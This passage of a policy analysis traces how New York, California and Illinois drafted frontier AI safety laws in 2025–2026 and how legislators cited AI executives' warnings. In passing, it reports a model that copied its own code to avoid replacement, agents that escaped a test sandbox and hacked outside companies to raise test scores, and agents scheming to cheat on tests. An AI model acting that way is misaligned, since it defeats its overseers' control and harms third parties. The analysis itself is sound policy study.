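The Senate passed the bill by 58 votes to 1, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025). Lobbying against the bill had done little to reduce its support there. The Consumer Technology Association issued its *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) on behalf of more than 1,200 companies three days before the vote. The next day the AI Alliance (2025), writing for developers and users of open-source AI, told legislative leaders that the bill was unworkable and would damage New York's position as a centre for AI.

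The open-source objection has some force against the ban. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back or control how others modify them, so it has to judge the risk before release. Under the June text, the company could have been liable for harm by strangers if the misuse was foreseeable and better safeguards could have prevented it. Withholding the weights might have been the only safe choice for developers of open models. Supporters could reply that the weights of a model that makes mass killing substantially easier should not be public.

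Critics also worried about who would decide that a risk was unreasonable. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argued that the phrase "unreasonable risk" would give the Attorney General extraordinary discretion. That overstates her power, since she would have had to sue and persuade a court. But a developer would have had to decide whether to release a model before any court had explained the standard, and could have faced a $10 million penalty if it guessed wrong.

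Criticism from Jack Clark of Anthropic was more awkward for the sponsors, because they had cited his company in support of the bill. The Reason Foundation relayed his criticism of the bill's definitions. He wrote on social media that state proposals should be narrowly focused on transparency and "not overly prescriptive", and that ideally the country would have a single rule. He also warned that multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations posed a real risk to smaller companies.

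Bores replied that Anthropic had "repeatedly stressed the urgency and importance of the public safety threats" that the bill addressed, yet those threats were "surprisingly absent" from Clark's criticism. He was using the argument from AI leaders' own warnings against a company that still stood by its warnings. This did not rebut Clark's criticism, since Clark could agree about the danger and still think the bill badly drafted.

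Bores had a stronger case when he called the claim about smaller companies misleading. The June text covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training frontier models. A start-up that spent $5 million adapting someone else's model would not have qualified on that basis alone. The $10 million penalty was a maximum, and the amount depended on how severe the violation was. Clark did have a point, because the maximum applied to every duty, including record-keeping, and a young company might spend $100 million on training well before it earned that much.

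Bores told Transformer that some Californian venture capital groups opposed to the bill had refused to negotiate over specific edits. The description fits Andreessen Horowitz, a funder of the super PAC Leading the Future. Bores compared the groups' approach to that of the tobacco and oil industries, saying that groups that had lost the argument wanted to "carpet bomb the legislative process with money".

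The sponsors said that opponents had spent millions but gave no breakdown. According to Fisher Phillips, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter that urged states to act and warned of a "race to the bottom".

### Hochul's rewrite

New York's procedure gave Governor Hochul six months to consider the RAISE Act. By custom, legislators don't send the governor a bill until she asks for it, and she can negotiate changes in return for her signature, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*. Legislators delivered RAISE on 9 December, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025), and she signed it ten days later. She signed the June text on the understanding that the legislature would replace it with the agreed one. Lawyers call this a chapter amendment, and Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, noted that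 Hochul had actively used the practice.

By then the governor's office had proposed edits that would have brought RAISE much closer to SB 53. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* quoted someone who had read the edits as saying, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Her office replied that campaign donations did not influence her decisions. One anonymous person's gut reaction is weak evidence, and she had also received money from the other side, as Bores had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for her campaign. She also had an ordinary reason to prefer California's text, which spared companies a second set of rules while the president was threatening states over their AI laws.

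Her memo on signing described the changes as "certain clarifications", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), introduced on 6 January, repeals the June text entirely and replaces it with a version of California's. It removes the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and the duty to put appropriate safeguards in place. A large developer must follow its own safety plan, but the state sets no minimum standard for that plan.

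The new text also narrows what developers must report. In June, Gounardes gave the theft of a dangerous model as an example of an incident companies would have to disclose. Under the new text, as in California, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a hostile government stole a model, the developer would have no duty under this provision to tell the state until someone was hurt.

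New York went beyond California in other respects. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, will administer the law. It can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements, so New York may be able to tighten the rules without passing another law. A large developer must file a statement with the office naming its owners, and cannot develop or operate a frontier model in the state unless that statement is current. This is registration, which Cruz had mocked in Washington, but the provision does not let the office refuse a statement because a model is dangerous.

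The replacement opens with ten findings that largely repeat California's, including the hope that AI will help with wildfire forecasting. The legislature kept the "concern" about catastrophic risks but dropped California's examples of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The findings do not mention whistleblowers, the Working Group or any executive. The June text had no findings, so these are the only official reasons in New York's statute.

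The sponsors presented the result as a victory. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) emphasised the new office, the shorter deadline and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. These improve on California's law, but the bill that the legislature passed had set the maximum for a repeat violation at $30 million. The release said that the sponsors had overcome lobbyists who spent millions trying to "kill or water down" the bill, and did not mention that the ban had been removed. It cited the International AI Safety Report and the Working Group's warning about delay, but did not mention Altman or any other executive.

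Developers praised the law more readily after the rewrite. Wikiwand's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* records support from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose head of external affairs, Sarah Heck, said the two states' laws should inspire Congress to build on them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considered the similarity between the laws the main achievement, because it undercut fears that states would burden companies with conflicting rules. That is a real benefit, but to get it, New York gave up the one provision that would have stopped a developer from releasing a model it knew to be unreasonably dangerous.

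In April 2026, Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* that the state had finalised the law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the January amendment requires the new office to publish its first annual report on safety incidents in 2028.

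## Did the leaders' change of language weaken the argument and alter the bills?

In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that prior approval of AI models would be disastrous. By the end of July the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act had claimed him as an ally in a headline, while Wiener barely mentioned executives in his case for SB 53. Legislators in both states were watching the same companies at the same time but argued differently, so the companies' change of tone probably did not determine how anyone argued, though it did make parts of the old argument harder to use.

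That argument had four premises: the leaders know the technology, they speak against their own interest, they still believe the warning, and the warning supports the bill in question.

### The four premises in 2025

Developers' admissions about the limits of their own knowledge were more awkward than Altman's remarks in May, which did not make him less of an expert. In August the San Francisco Public Press quoted Amodei's remark that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work." Steve Newman, the creator of Google Docs, told a state Senate hearing on SB 53 that he had never seen a technology "less well understood by the people who are building it."

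Members of California's Working Group wrote that AI companies have the fullest information about their models. They also wrote, in a passage that staff quoted in the California Legislature's July analysis of SB 53, that developers alone are "simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology". The two claims are compatible, because a company can know more than anyone else about its models and still not know enough. That is a reason to want outside evaluators and to discount any chief executive's confidence, including the confidence Altman showed in 2025.

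The premise that the leaders spoke against their own interest is more complicated. A court that admits a statement against interest asks whether it hurt the speaker when he made it, so a later change of mind does not cancel it. But the change can alter how we read the original statement. In 2023 Altman asked for licensing of systems that nobody had yet built, and he opposed prior approval by the time it would have been a heavy burden on OpenAI. A sceptic can reasonably conclude that he had risked little by asking.

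The warning is a separate statement, and Altman repeated it. His July 2025 remarks on biological threats arguably satisfy this premise better than his 2023 testimony. In 2023 he combined his warning with a request for regulation, so a listener could suspect that he wanted rules smaller rivals couldn't afford. By July 2025 OpenAI was seeking relief from state laws on frontier models, and talk of bioweapons made that relief harder to justify. The remarks were not much of an admission, though, because Lehane had already used the same threats to argue for voluntary federal testing in place of state rules.

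Company test results were better evidence, and California's staff used them. Their July analysis quoted Google's published documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had crossed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks. Google thought that revisions in the next few months might reach its critical level, at which a model cuts the cost of a serious attack by a factor of ten or more. Staff also quoted OpenAI's statement that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, which New York's sponsors had quoted too. Reports of dangerous capabilities can also serve as advertising, but a published threshold gives outsiders something to check, and the test result still stands when the company's chief executive changes his message in Washington.

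Altman and Amodei were still warning of catastrophic risk in 2025, but quoting other signatories of the 2023 extinction statement showed only what they had been willing to sign two years earlier. Legislative staff working on SB 53 wrote, accurately, that loss of control was one of the concerns that had "led" heads of major AI companies to sign the statement, and they kept the sentence in the California Legislature's September analysis. They did not add that some of those companies had since asked the federal government to override state laws of this kind. Legislators might have wanted to know this, although it bears more on whether the companies would accept the bill than on whether AI is dangerous.

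Altman's change did most damage to the last premise. In 2024 a supporter of SB 1047 could still claim that he had wanted something stricter. After he told Senator Lummis that a patchwork of state rules would be quite bad, nobody could honestly cite him in support of a state bill. But his strongest objection, that it would be "disastrous", was to prior approval, which neither SB 53 nor RAISE required. Opponents who quoted the word against either bill would have stretched his meaning about as far as supporters had earlier stretched his call for licences.

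### Who used the change

Senator Cruz took advantage of the leaders' change of language. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that he told the May hearing the country could not allow regulation, "even the supposedly benign kind", to choke innovation. He promised a bill to shield AI start-ups from state rules, and executives at the hearing agreed that heavy regulation would help China.

In the state debates, the clearest case of opponents using a company leader's words was when the Reason Foundation cited complaints about RAISE by Anthropic's Jack Clark. Opponents had little to quote in California, because the big developers left it to their trade associations to oppose SB 53 and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

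Altman's change could also have fed the suspicion that the 2023 warnings were a strategy. That suspicion had surprisingly little influence on the fights over the two bills, probably because few people there stood to gain from raising it. A trade association could not easily accuse its own members' chief executives of having exaggerated. Campaigners who distrusted the companies mostly wanted regulation, and the warnings helped them. Cruz came closest when he said that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported Biden's approach, but he was accusing them of poor judgment, not deception. The Daily Caller News Foundation compared Altman's call for licensing with his new testimony and observed that he now presented regulation, "rather than runaway algorithms", as the chief threat, but it did not allege a motive.

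Supporters of regulation made better use of the change, treating it as a reason not to rely on voluntary restraint. The San Francisco Public Press opened its August article by saying that companies were resisting oversight while building systems they "admit" could pose catastrophic risks. It reported OpenAI's warning that its latest AI outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of laboratory knowledge, and then described the lobbying against state rules. Lovely had made the same charge against the companies in 2024, with older evidence. The article was too sweeping in listing Anthropic among the companies that generally supported President Trump's stance, because Amodei had publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium two months earlier and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a month later.

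Bores made the point more carefully when he told IAPP in June that companies had made commitments under Biden and at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but that "we saw behavior that didn't add up to those commitments." He said RAISE would require less of them than they had promised. IAPP's article gives no example of the behaviour he meant. His argument needs one, because a company can lobby against a law and still keep its safety promises, so OpenAI's requests to the White House do not show that it broke any.

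The change of language supports the narrower inference that if a chief executive can go from requesting licences to opposing prior approval in two years, his company can drop a voluntary safety plan just as fast. Someone who believes Altman was entirely sincere in 2023 can accept this, since sincere people also change their minds under pressure. Oddly, Gounardes and Bores did not use this argument against him in July, and instead said that he was right.

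### Findings are a poor guide

Neither SB 53's sixteen findings nor the findings in SB 1047 name an executive, so the omission from SB 53 doesn't show that the companies' new tone changed the bill. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that went to Newsom, has four findings. The first two, on California's lead in AI and the benefits to expect from it, are nearly word for word the ones that open SB 53. The third says that AI might be used to create weapons of mass destruction, and the fourth says that the state has a role in avoiding the worst risks and keeping computing power accessible to researchers and start-ups. Legislators seldom put quotations into findings, since a finding has to make sense for as long as the law lasts.

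SB 1047's findings were about a threat, while most of SB 53's are about who has information, how the public might get it, and how employees might report it. The legislature also became more cautious in describing the danger. The July draft of SB 53 included a finding of "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks. The enacted version changed this to a "concern", although another finding still cites the Working Group and testimony as evidence. Published evidence had not shrunk over the summer, so the softer word probably came out of the same bargaining that narrowed the rest of the bill.

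The advocacy around the bills did shift. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for the bill's first hearing there in April 2024, gave the argument from leaders' own warnings in full. Staff quoted the Future of Life Institute's pause letter at length and noted Musk's signature. They quoted the extinction statement, named Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's then chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, as signatories, and concluded that the need to respond "now is evident". They also pointed out that California's legislature had endorsed the Asilomar Principles in 2018. Those principles, which came out of a 2017 meeting of AI researchers, describe the risks of AI as potentially catastrophic or existential, and Hassabis was among their endorsers.

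A year later the same committee, under the same chair, considered SB 53. The California Legislature's April analysis of the bill carries the same staff initials. In arguing for whistleblower protections, staff called the "existential risks" of AI well documented and cited no company leader in support.

That hearing took place on 8 April 2025, a month before Altman's testimony. The bill was also much smaller at that point. Staff were explaining why an engineer should be able to report a danger without losing her job, which needs less proof than a rule about when a company may train a model. The Assembly's staff mentioned the extinction statement again in July, when the bill had grown, but in one sentence and without names.

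### The order of events

| Date | Bills and governors | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Senate committee hears SB 1047, which already has a whistleblower section | |
| Summer 2024 | Bores sends developers a first draft of RAISE (August) | OpenAI, Google and Meta resist SB 1047 |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and convenes the Working Group | |
| December 2024 | Bores produces a second draft | |
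| 27 February 2025 | Wiener amends SB 53, which he introduced in January | |
| 5 March 2025 | Bores introduces RAISE, with audits and a whistleblower section | |
| 13 March 2025 | | OpenAI asks the White House for relief from state frontier laws |
| 27 March 2025 | SB 53's text includes a whistleblower section | |
| 8 May 2025 | | Altman calls prior approval "disastrous" |
| 12 June 2025 | New York's legislature passes RAISE without audits or the whistleblower section | |
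| 17 June 2025 | Working Group publishes its final report | |
| 8 July 2025 | Wiener adds transparency duties to SB 53 | |
| 31 July 2025 | RAISE's sponsors publish "Sam Altman is Right" | |
| September 2025 | Wiener narrows SB 53; Newsom signs it | Anthropic endorses SB 53 |

Nothing that OpenAI or Altman said in 2025 can have prompted the original RAISE bill, because Bores was already circulating drafts of it in 2024. In an interview for Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety*, he said that he sent the first draft to all the major developers in August 2024 and received their edits, then did the same with the December draft. The first draft therefore went out before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and about seven months before OpenAI wrote to the White House.

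The companies' change of language could still have affected later versions of the bills, but the order of events doesn't fit that idea well. If legislators had turned to insiders for warnings because the companies were saying less about danger, RAISE should have gained whistleblower protections during the spring, but it had them in March and had lost them by June.

Whistleblower protection in California is older still. Wiener probably added it to SB 53 when he first amended the bill on 27 February 2025, two weeks before OpenAI's submission, and it had been added by 27 March at the latest. He had already written much the same protection into SB 1047. The April 2024 version of that bill protected employees who reported that a developer was breaking the law. The version that reached Newsom also protected those who had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical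 harm. Company employees may have helped bring about that extension. In 2024 a group of OpenAI insiders published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which the San Francisco Public Press later cited in its case for SB 53.

That leaves the transparency duties, which Wiener added to SB 53 two months after Altman's testimony. Judging by the dates alone, the testimony could have played a part.

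### Other explanations

Much of what looks new in SB 53 comes from SB 1047, the vetoed bill whose other provisions Wiener gave up. Like SB 53, SB 1047 required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol and report incidents to the Attorney General. It also required them to take reasonable care, be able to shut a model down, and not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Leaders' warnings of catastrophe naturally support these additional requirements, which are meant to prevent one directly. Once Wiener's bill required only disclosure, its supporters had to explain why disclosure was worth having, and a chief executive's fear of extinction is little help in doing so.

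The evidence that the Working Group shaped SB 53's July amendments is strong. Wiener told a hearing that the panel had made "a number of very solid policy recommendations" and that "we then incorporated them into SB 53." He added them three weeks after the panel's final report, and staff matched the provisions to its text. The panel grew out of Newsom's veto, in which he had written that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, but that it had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Wiener needed Newsom's signature, so he had good reason to cite evidence that Newsom had commissioned. In announcing the signing, Governor Newsom's office (2025) described the state as balancing its support for AI with "commonsense laws" and referred to guardrails to "understand and reduce risk".

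The panel's views do not explain what Wiener later removed, since its members had favoured outside evaluation and broad protection for whistleblowers. The search for a bill that could pass is the better explanation. The California Chamber of Commerce had signalled early what business might accept. In its *2025 Business Issues* (2025), from February, the Chamber attacked SB 1047 but said it was open to supporting commitments in an executive order or a new bill, perhaps building on federal safety standards. It also wanted nationally consistent rules. OpenAI asked for preemption a month later, so the wish for a lighter, federally aligned regime was hardly new for business in 2025.

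SB 53 at first met much less opposition than SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that had officially opposed SB 1047, and six professional organisations that opposed SB 53 by mid-August. The SB 53 count leaves out the last month of lobbying, when opponents won most of their changes. Even so, the drop in opposition gave Wiener little reason to confront the companies with their old statements.

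Bores was under similar pressure. In November he told Tech Brew that RAISE was light-touch regulation that only required developers to write a safety plan and follow it. But the bill on Hochul's desk also banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. He was negotiating with her office at about that time, and the ban was dropped.

Developers' own safety frameworks explain some of SB 53's detail. Staff working on the bill pointed out that Anthropic had used a $100 million revenue threshold in its 7 July transparency proposal, and the committee added the same figure to the bill on 16 July. Staff also justified the duty to disclose danger thresholds by saying these were already "ubiquitous" in the industry. But the frameworks can't explain the timing, because in 2024 Wiener's office was already describing SB 1047 as a way to codify companies' commitments.

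There was also more evidence by 2025. In April 2024 Wiener argued that existing models did not yet have hazardous capabilities but showed "warning signs". By July 2025 staff could cite the International AI Safety Report, published that January, company documents like Google's, and newer experiments. In one experiment, a model about to be replaced copied its own code onto the computer meant for its successor. Someone who can cite test results has less need for a list of famous signatories. This explanation is only partly right, because staff also relied on older work that had been available to SB 1047's supporters. In a 2022 study, researchers altered a drug-discovery system to seek toxic molecules, and within six hours it had proposed 40,000 potential chemical weapons.

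The effect of federal preemption is the hardest to assess. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to limit a state's funding if its AI rules might get in the way. The San Francisco Public Press asked what this meant for Newsom's commitment to regulating dangerous AI. His spokeswoman, Tara Gallegos, said he would not put Californians at risk because of Trump's threats. She defended laws on deepfake pornography and robocall scams but did not say whether he still wanted a frontier law. That omission might have reflected caution about Washington or a governor's ordinary reluctance to comment on a pending bill.

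The fight over preemption encouraged supporters. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's co-sponsors, wrote that the Senate's 99 to 1 vote showed that waiting for Congress was "not a coherent strategy". Bores gave federal inaction as a main reason for RAISE. He partly accepted the companies' complaint, saying that 50 different rules forever would not be good, and wanted states to experiment until Congress could adopt what worked.

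Preemption is also the only way the developers' new requests may have altered a law. OpenAI and Google asked Washington to override state frontier laws. The threat of an override made it safer for a governor to sign a text that another state had already adopted, and Hochul replaced most of RAISE with California's text eight days after Trump's December order. Her office had proposed such edits before the order, so the threat can't be the whole cause. If the threat did matter, it was because the companies had asked for preemption, and Altman's tone at a hearing had little to do with it.

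### What would separate them

New York and California make a rough natural experiment. Sponsors in both states saw the same change in the companies, but only California had a panel appointed by its governor, the Working Group. If the change had made executives' warnings embarrassing to quote, sponsors in both states should have quoted them less. New York's sponsors instead used them more prominently after May than before. This suggests that the difference between the states had a local cause, most likely the Working Group. But two states are a tiny sample, and they differed in other ways. For example, Bores was about to run for Congress against AI industry money, so he had more use for a provocative headline than Wiener did.

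Comparing more states would help, and Bores mentioned similar efforts in Illinois, Massachusetts, Vermont and Colorado. If the panel explains California's reticence about citing executives, sponsors in states without a panel should have kept citing them about as often as Bores did. A fairer comparison within California would be between the Assembly privacy committee's 2025 analysis and whatever its staff wrote about SB 1047, because the 2024 Senate analysis came from a different committee, which may have had different habits.

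The sponsors' own accounts suggest that they were thinking about the previous bill and about Congress. When Tech Brew asked Bores why he had focused on catastrophic harm, he said that nobody else was really addressing it and that the federal government had done nothing. He cited the Working Group's warning that governments had limited time to act, and compared AI to social media, which legislators were trying to regulate 10 to 20 years late. He did not mention any executive's change of mind. In a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode recorded after SB 53 became law (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), the discussion of Wiener's experience centred on the lessons of SB 1047.

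Interviews after the event are weak evidence, however, because a politician would rather say that he followed the experts than that he traded provisions for votes. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had been involved in SB 53's late amendments, Wiener's spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions."

Documents from the time would be more reliable. They should exist in New York, since Bores says that every major developer received his August and December 2024 drafts and that he got marked-up copies back. Those copies would show which provisions the companies resisted before any of them publicly changed its tone, and whether their objections in 2025 were new.

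## Did legislators quote AI leaders again when the warnings returned in 2026?

If the companies' quieter language in 2025 pushed legislators towards other arguments, legislators should have gone back to quoting AI leaders once those leaders sounded alarmed again. Amodei gave them an early chance in January 2026, when he published a 38-page essay. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he wrote "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". He also complained that alarm had peaked in 2023 and 2024, often in language borrowed from religion or science fiction, and that people had since swung towards talking about AI's opportunities and ignoring its threats.

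According to Semafor, the essay listed transparency regulation among the things democracies needed. A legislator could therefore quote a current warning from the head of a leading developer to support roughly the kind of law that California and New York had just passed. By September, Altman, Musk and Hassabis had joined Amodei in calling for slower development. Yet the sponsors of the 2026 state laws mostly did not quote such warnings, and talked instead about incidents, outside checks and the federal government's failure to act.

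### Illinois, before the summer

Illinois legislators finished their frontier AI law before most of the year's warnings. Senate Democrats announced SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 13 May. The Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House passed it unanimously, WAND reported. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. OpenAI disclosed two weeks after the signing that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, and AI workers published the summer's best-known open letter three weeks after it, so neither event can explain the law.

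The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes most of its text from the two earlier states, including California's definition of catastrophic risk and New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It adds a requirement that, from 2028, large frontier developers hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they are following the law's rules on safety frameworks. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

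Critics objected to the audits for opposite reasons. Ninia Linero of TechNet, the trade group that had also sought changes to SB 53, told a committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, thought the auditors would have too little to judge. He pointed out that a company could do everything its framework promised and still release something risky (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Wisor's complaint partly answers Linero's, since an auditor who mainly compares a company with its own plan has less room for subjective judgment.

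Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor, justified the audits by telling Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations*, "We need to have outside reporting rather than reporting from within." This goes a step beyond the transparency rationale by assuming that a company's own disclosures need checking. When the bill passed, she spoke of "transparency, accountability and public safety", according to MLex's *Illinois Democrat celebrates passage of state AI safety bill* (2026). She also cited the speed of adoption, noting that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months while Facebook took four and a half years. That explains why legislators felt rushed, but a product's popularity is weak evidence of whether it could help kill 50 people.

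At the signing, Edly-Allen said Illinois would not wait for Congress. Pritzker accused federal politicians of being captive to special interests that profit from a lack of regulation. House Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch praised the law's "real transparency and accountability," according to his office's *Welch, House Democrats Deliver Nation-Leading AI Accountability Law*.

Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, relied on incidents, saying there had already been an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water and drainage utility. The law he was defending does not clearly cover either incident as he described it. Like SB 53, it leaves out cyberattacks that people direct, and the only weapons it covers are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

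Didech also alluded to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had described as too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public. In the remarks that Dougherty reported, this was the closest any sponsor came to arguing from AI leaders' own warnings. Anthropic's warning supports that argument better than Altman's fears in 2023 because it concerned a specific ability of one model, and Anthropic gave up sales by holding the model back, though the announcement also advertised how capable its technology was.

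### Reasons copied with the text

The Illinois law has no opening findings. An earlier House bill that Didech sponsored, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, has thirteen, which show where the law's official reasons would have come from. Most of them condense or repeat California's, and none names an executive.

Illinois is limited evidence because its sponsors adapted another state's bill and inherited much of the case for it. Still, if California's sponsors left out executives because they had the Working Group, sponsors in a state without such a panel should have quoted executives about as freely as Bores did. In their reported remarks, Illinois's sponsors cited neither a panel nor an executive. Either the Working Group mattered less than the contrast between California and New York suggested, or its arguments reached Illinois through the copied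 text.

Didech's bill was also stricter than the law, SB 315. It would have barred large developers from using or deploying a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, much like the ban dropped from New York's RAISE Act. SB 315's rules on safety frameworks contain no such ban. Didech's bill also defined employees as the state's general Whistleblower Act does and made any theft of a frontier model's weights a reportable incident, while SB 315 follows California's narrower wording on both.

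Edly-Allen had sponsored a Senate version of Didech's bill before switching to SB 315. She told Moore that the change came from "recommendations and red lines" in the negotiations. Didech nonetheless told the House that the final bill had strong protections for "employees who raise safety concerns", a wider group than the definition covers. Wiener had made the same mistake about SB 53.

### The developers' support

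The developers had changed their position on state law again by then. In March 2025 OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state rules on frontier models. In April 2026 Caitlin Niedermeyer, of the company's global affairs team, told an Illinois Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could help create "a de facto national direction of travel". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315 in May. Both companies still preferred one federal law but would accept a few matching state laws instead. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that lawmakers were seeking a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists.

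California's legislators had dropped yearly audits from SB 53 while trying to satisfy the industry's objections. Illinois kept the audits in its bill, which two of the leading developers supported and TechNet still opposed. The extra year that companies had to get used to audits may also have helped. Still, a company's support for a particular bill affects its contents more directly than its chief executive's warnings about catastrophic risk.

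OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 by name also helped the sponsors, who did not have to argue that a general warning supported their bill. Anthropic sent representatives to the signing, so Didech had little reason to confront the company with its own words.

That spring, Connecticut's legislators also included duties for frontier developers in a broader AI bill, SB 5, with coverage thresholds similar to Illinois's. IAPP described it as a compromise that followed three years of debate and the governor's threat to veto an earlier framework in 2024. The negotiation began well before the warnings of the following summer, so it was not a response to them.

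### The break-in and the employees' letter

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers to download. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

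Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. He later told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", to give society time to prepare for what the models could do. He had told senators in 2023 that developers might one day find something they did not understand and have to stop, so the remark was less of a reversal than it may have seemed from his 2025 testimony alone.

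The break-in would have been hard to classify under the new state laws. Under Illinois's definitions, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The closest category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents were being tested on hacking, not deception, so lawyers could argue either way. Scott Wiener's office had promoted the similar clause in SB 53 as a world first in *What They Are Saying*, a September 2025 press release.

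A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported a higher count the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Willison (2026) later reported 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence.

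The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI's endorsement was just as conditional. The company thought the world would need to slow AI development "at some point in the future" if it accelerated enough (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

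The letter was more useful to legislators than the 2023 extinction statement because it asked for a policy. But its signers addressed the federal government and hoped for international tools, so anyone who quoted it in support of a state bill would have had the same difficulty as those who had quoted Altman's call for a federal licence.

The letter also bears on the case for whistleblower protections, since more than a thousand AI workers signed it. They took less risk than a whistleblower would, because Amodei also signed and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and they did not reveal a hazard that their employers were hiding. The letter was good evidence that worry about the pace of AI was widespread inside the companies, but legislators would still need individual employees to report on particular models.

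### What the legislators said next

California's legislature approved SB 813 by 31 August, about a month after the letter. The bill would set up a system for independent organisations to assess the safety risks of AI systems. Its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, a former member of Congress, said it was time for California to take the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so", according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026). The summer's events may have made the final votes easier, but in that statement McNerney argued from federal inaction, as Wiener, Bores and Edly-Allen had all done before the break-in.

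On 3 September the sponsors of the three frontier laws, Bores, Gounardes, Wiener, Didech and Edly-Allen, responded to the break-in with *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They asked all the leading AI companies to negotiate and set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", and to let third parties verify that they were keeping to it. The sponsors quoted no AI leader and based their case on reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. They called this "a warning shot to us all".

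Two of the five had published "Sam Altman is Right" thirteen months earlier. By September 2026, Altman had said publicly that development might have to slow, which was very close to what they were asking for. They did not quote him, though a quotation would have suited a statement addressed to the labs. They did use the phrase "pace the frontier", which the employees' letter had popularized, but did not credit it to anyone.

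The most likely reason legislators did not quote the executives is that they had better evidence. In 2025 the sponsors had to rely on forecasts, tests and promises to argue that a model might escape its developer's control. After July 2026 they could point to a model that had. This makes 2026 an imperfect test of why legislators had stopped quoting executives, because the executives' warnings grew louder at the same time as the evidence improved. The lack of quotations in September therefore does not show that warnings would have been useless on their own. The September statement is also a small sample, since it was short and came from only five people.

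The press releases differ in emphasis. *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026) puts the request to slow down in its headline. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Scott Wiener's office, calls for a pact and cites GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first model to reach the company's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Committee staff had used the same kind of evidence for SB 53. In 2025, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign that bill, Wiener's office wrote that leading AI companies and researchers "acknowledge" a growing risk of catastrophe. It also circulated a comment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that the companies' leaders agreed with researchers like him about the danger. Wiener's office therefore used the leaders' agreement more openly in 2025, when the companies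 were supposed to have gone quiet, than in its September 2026 release.
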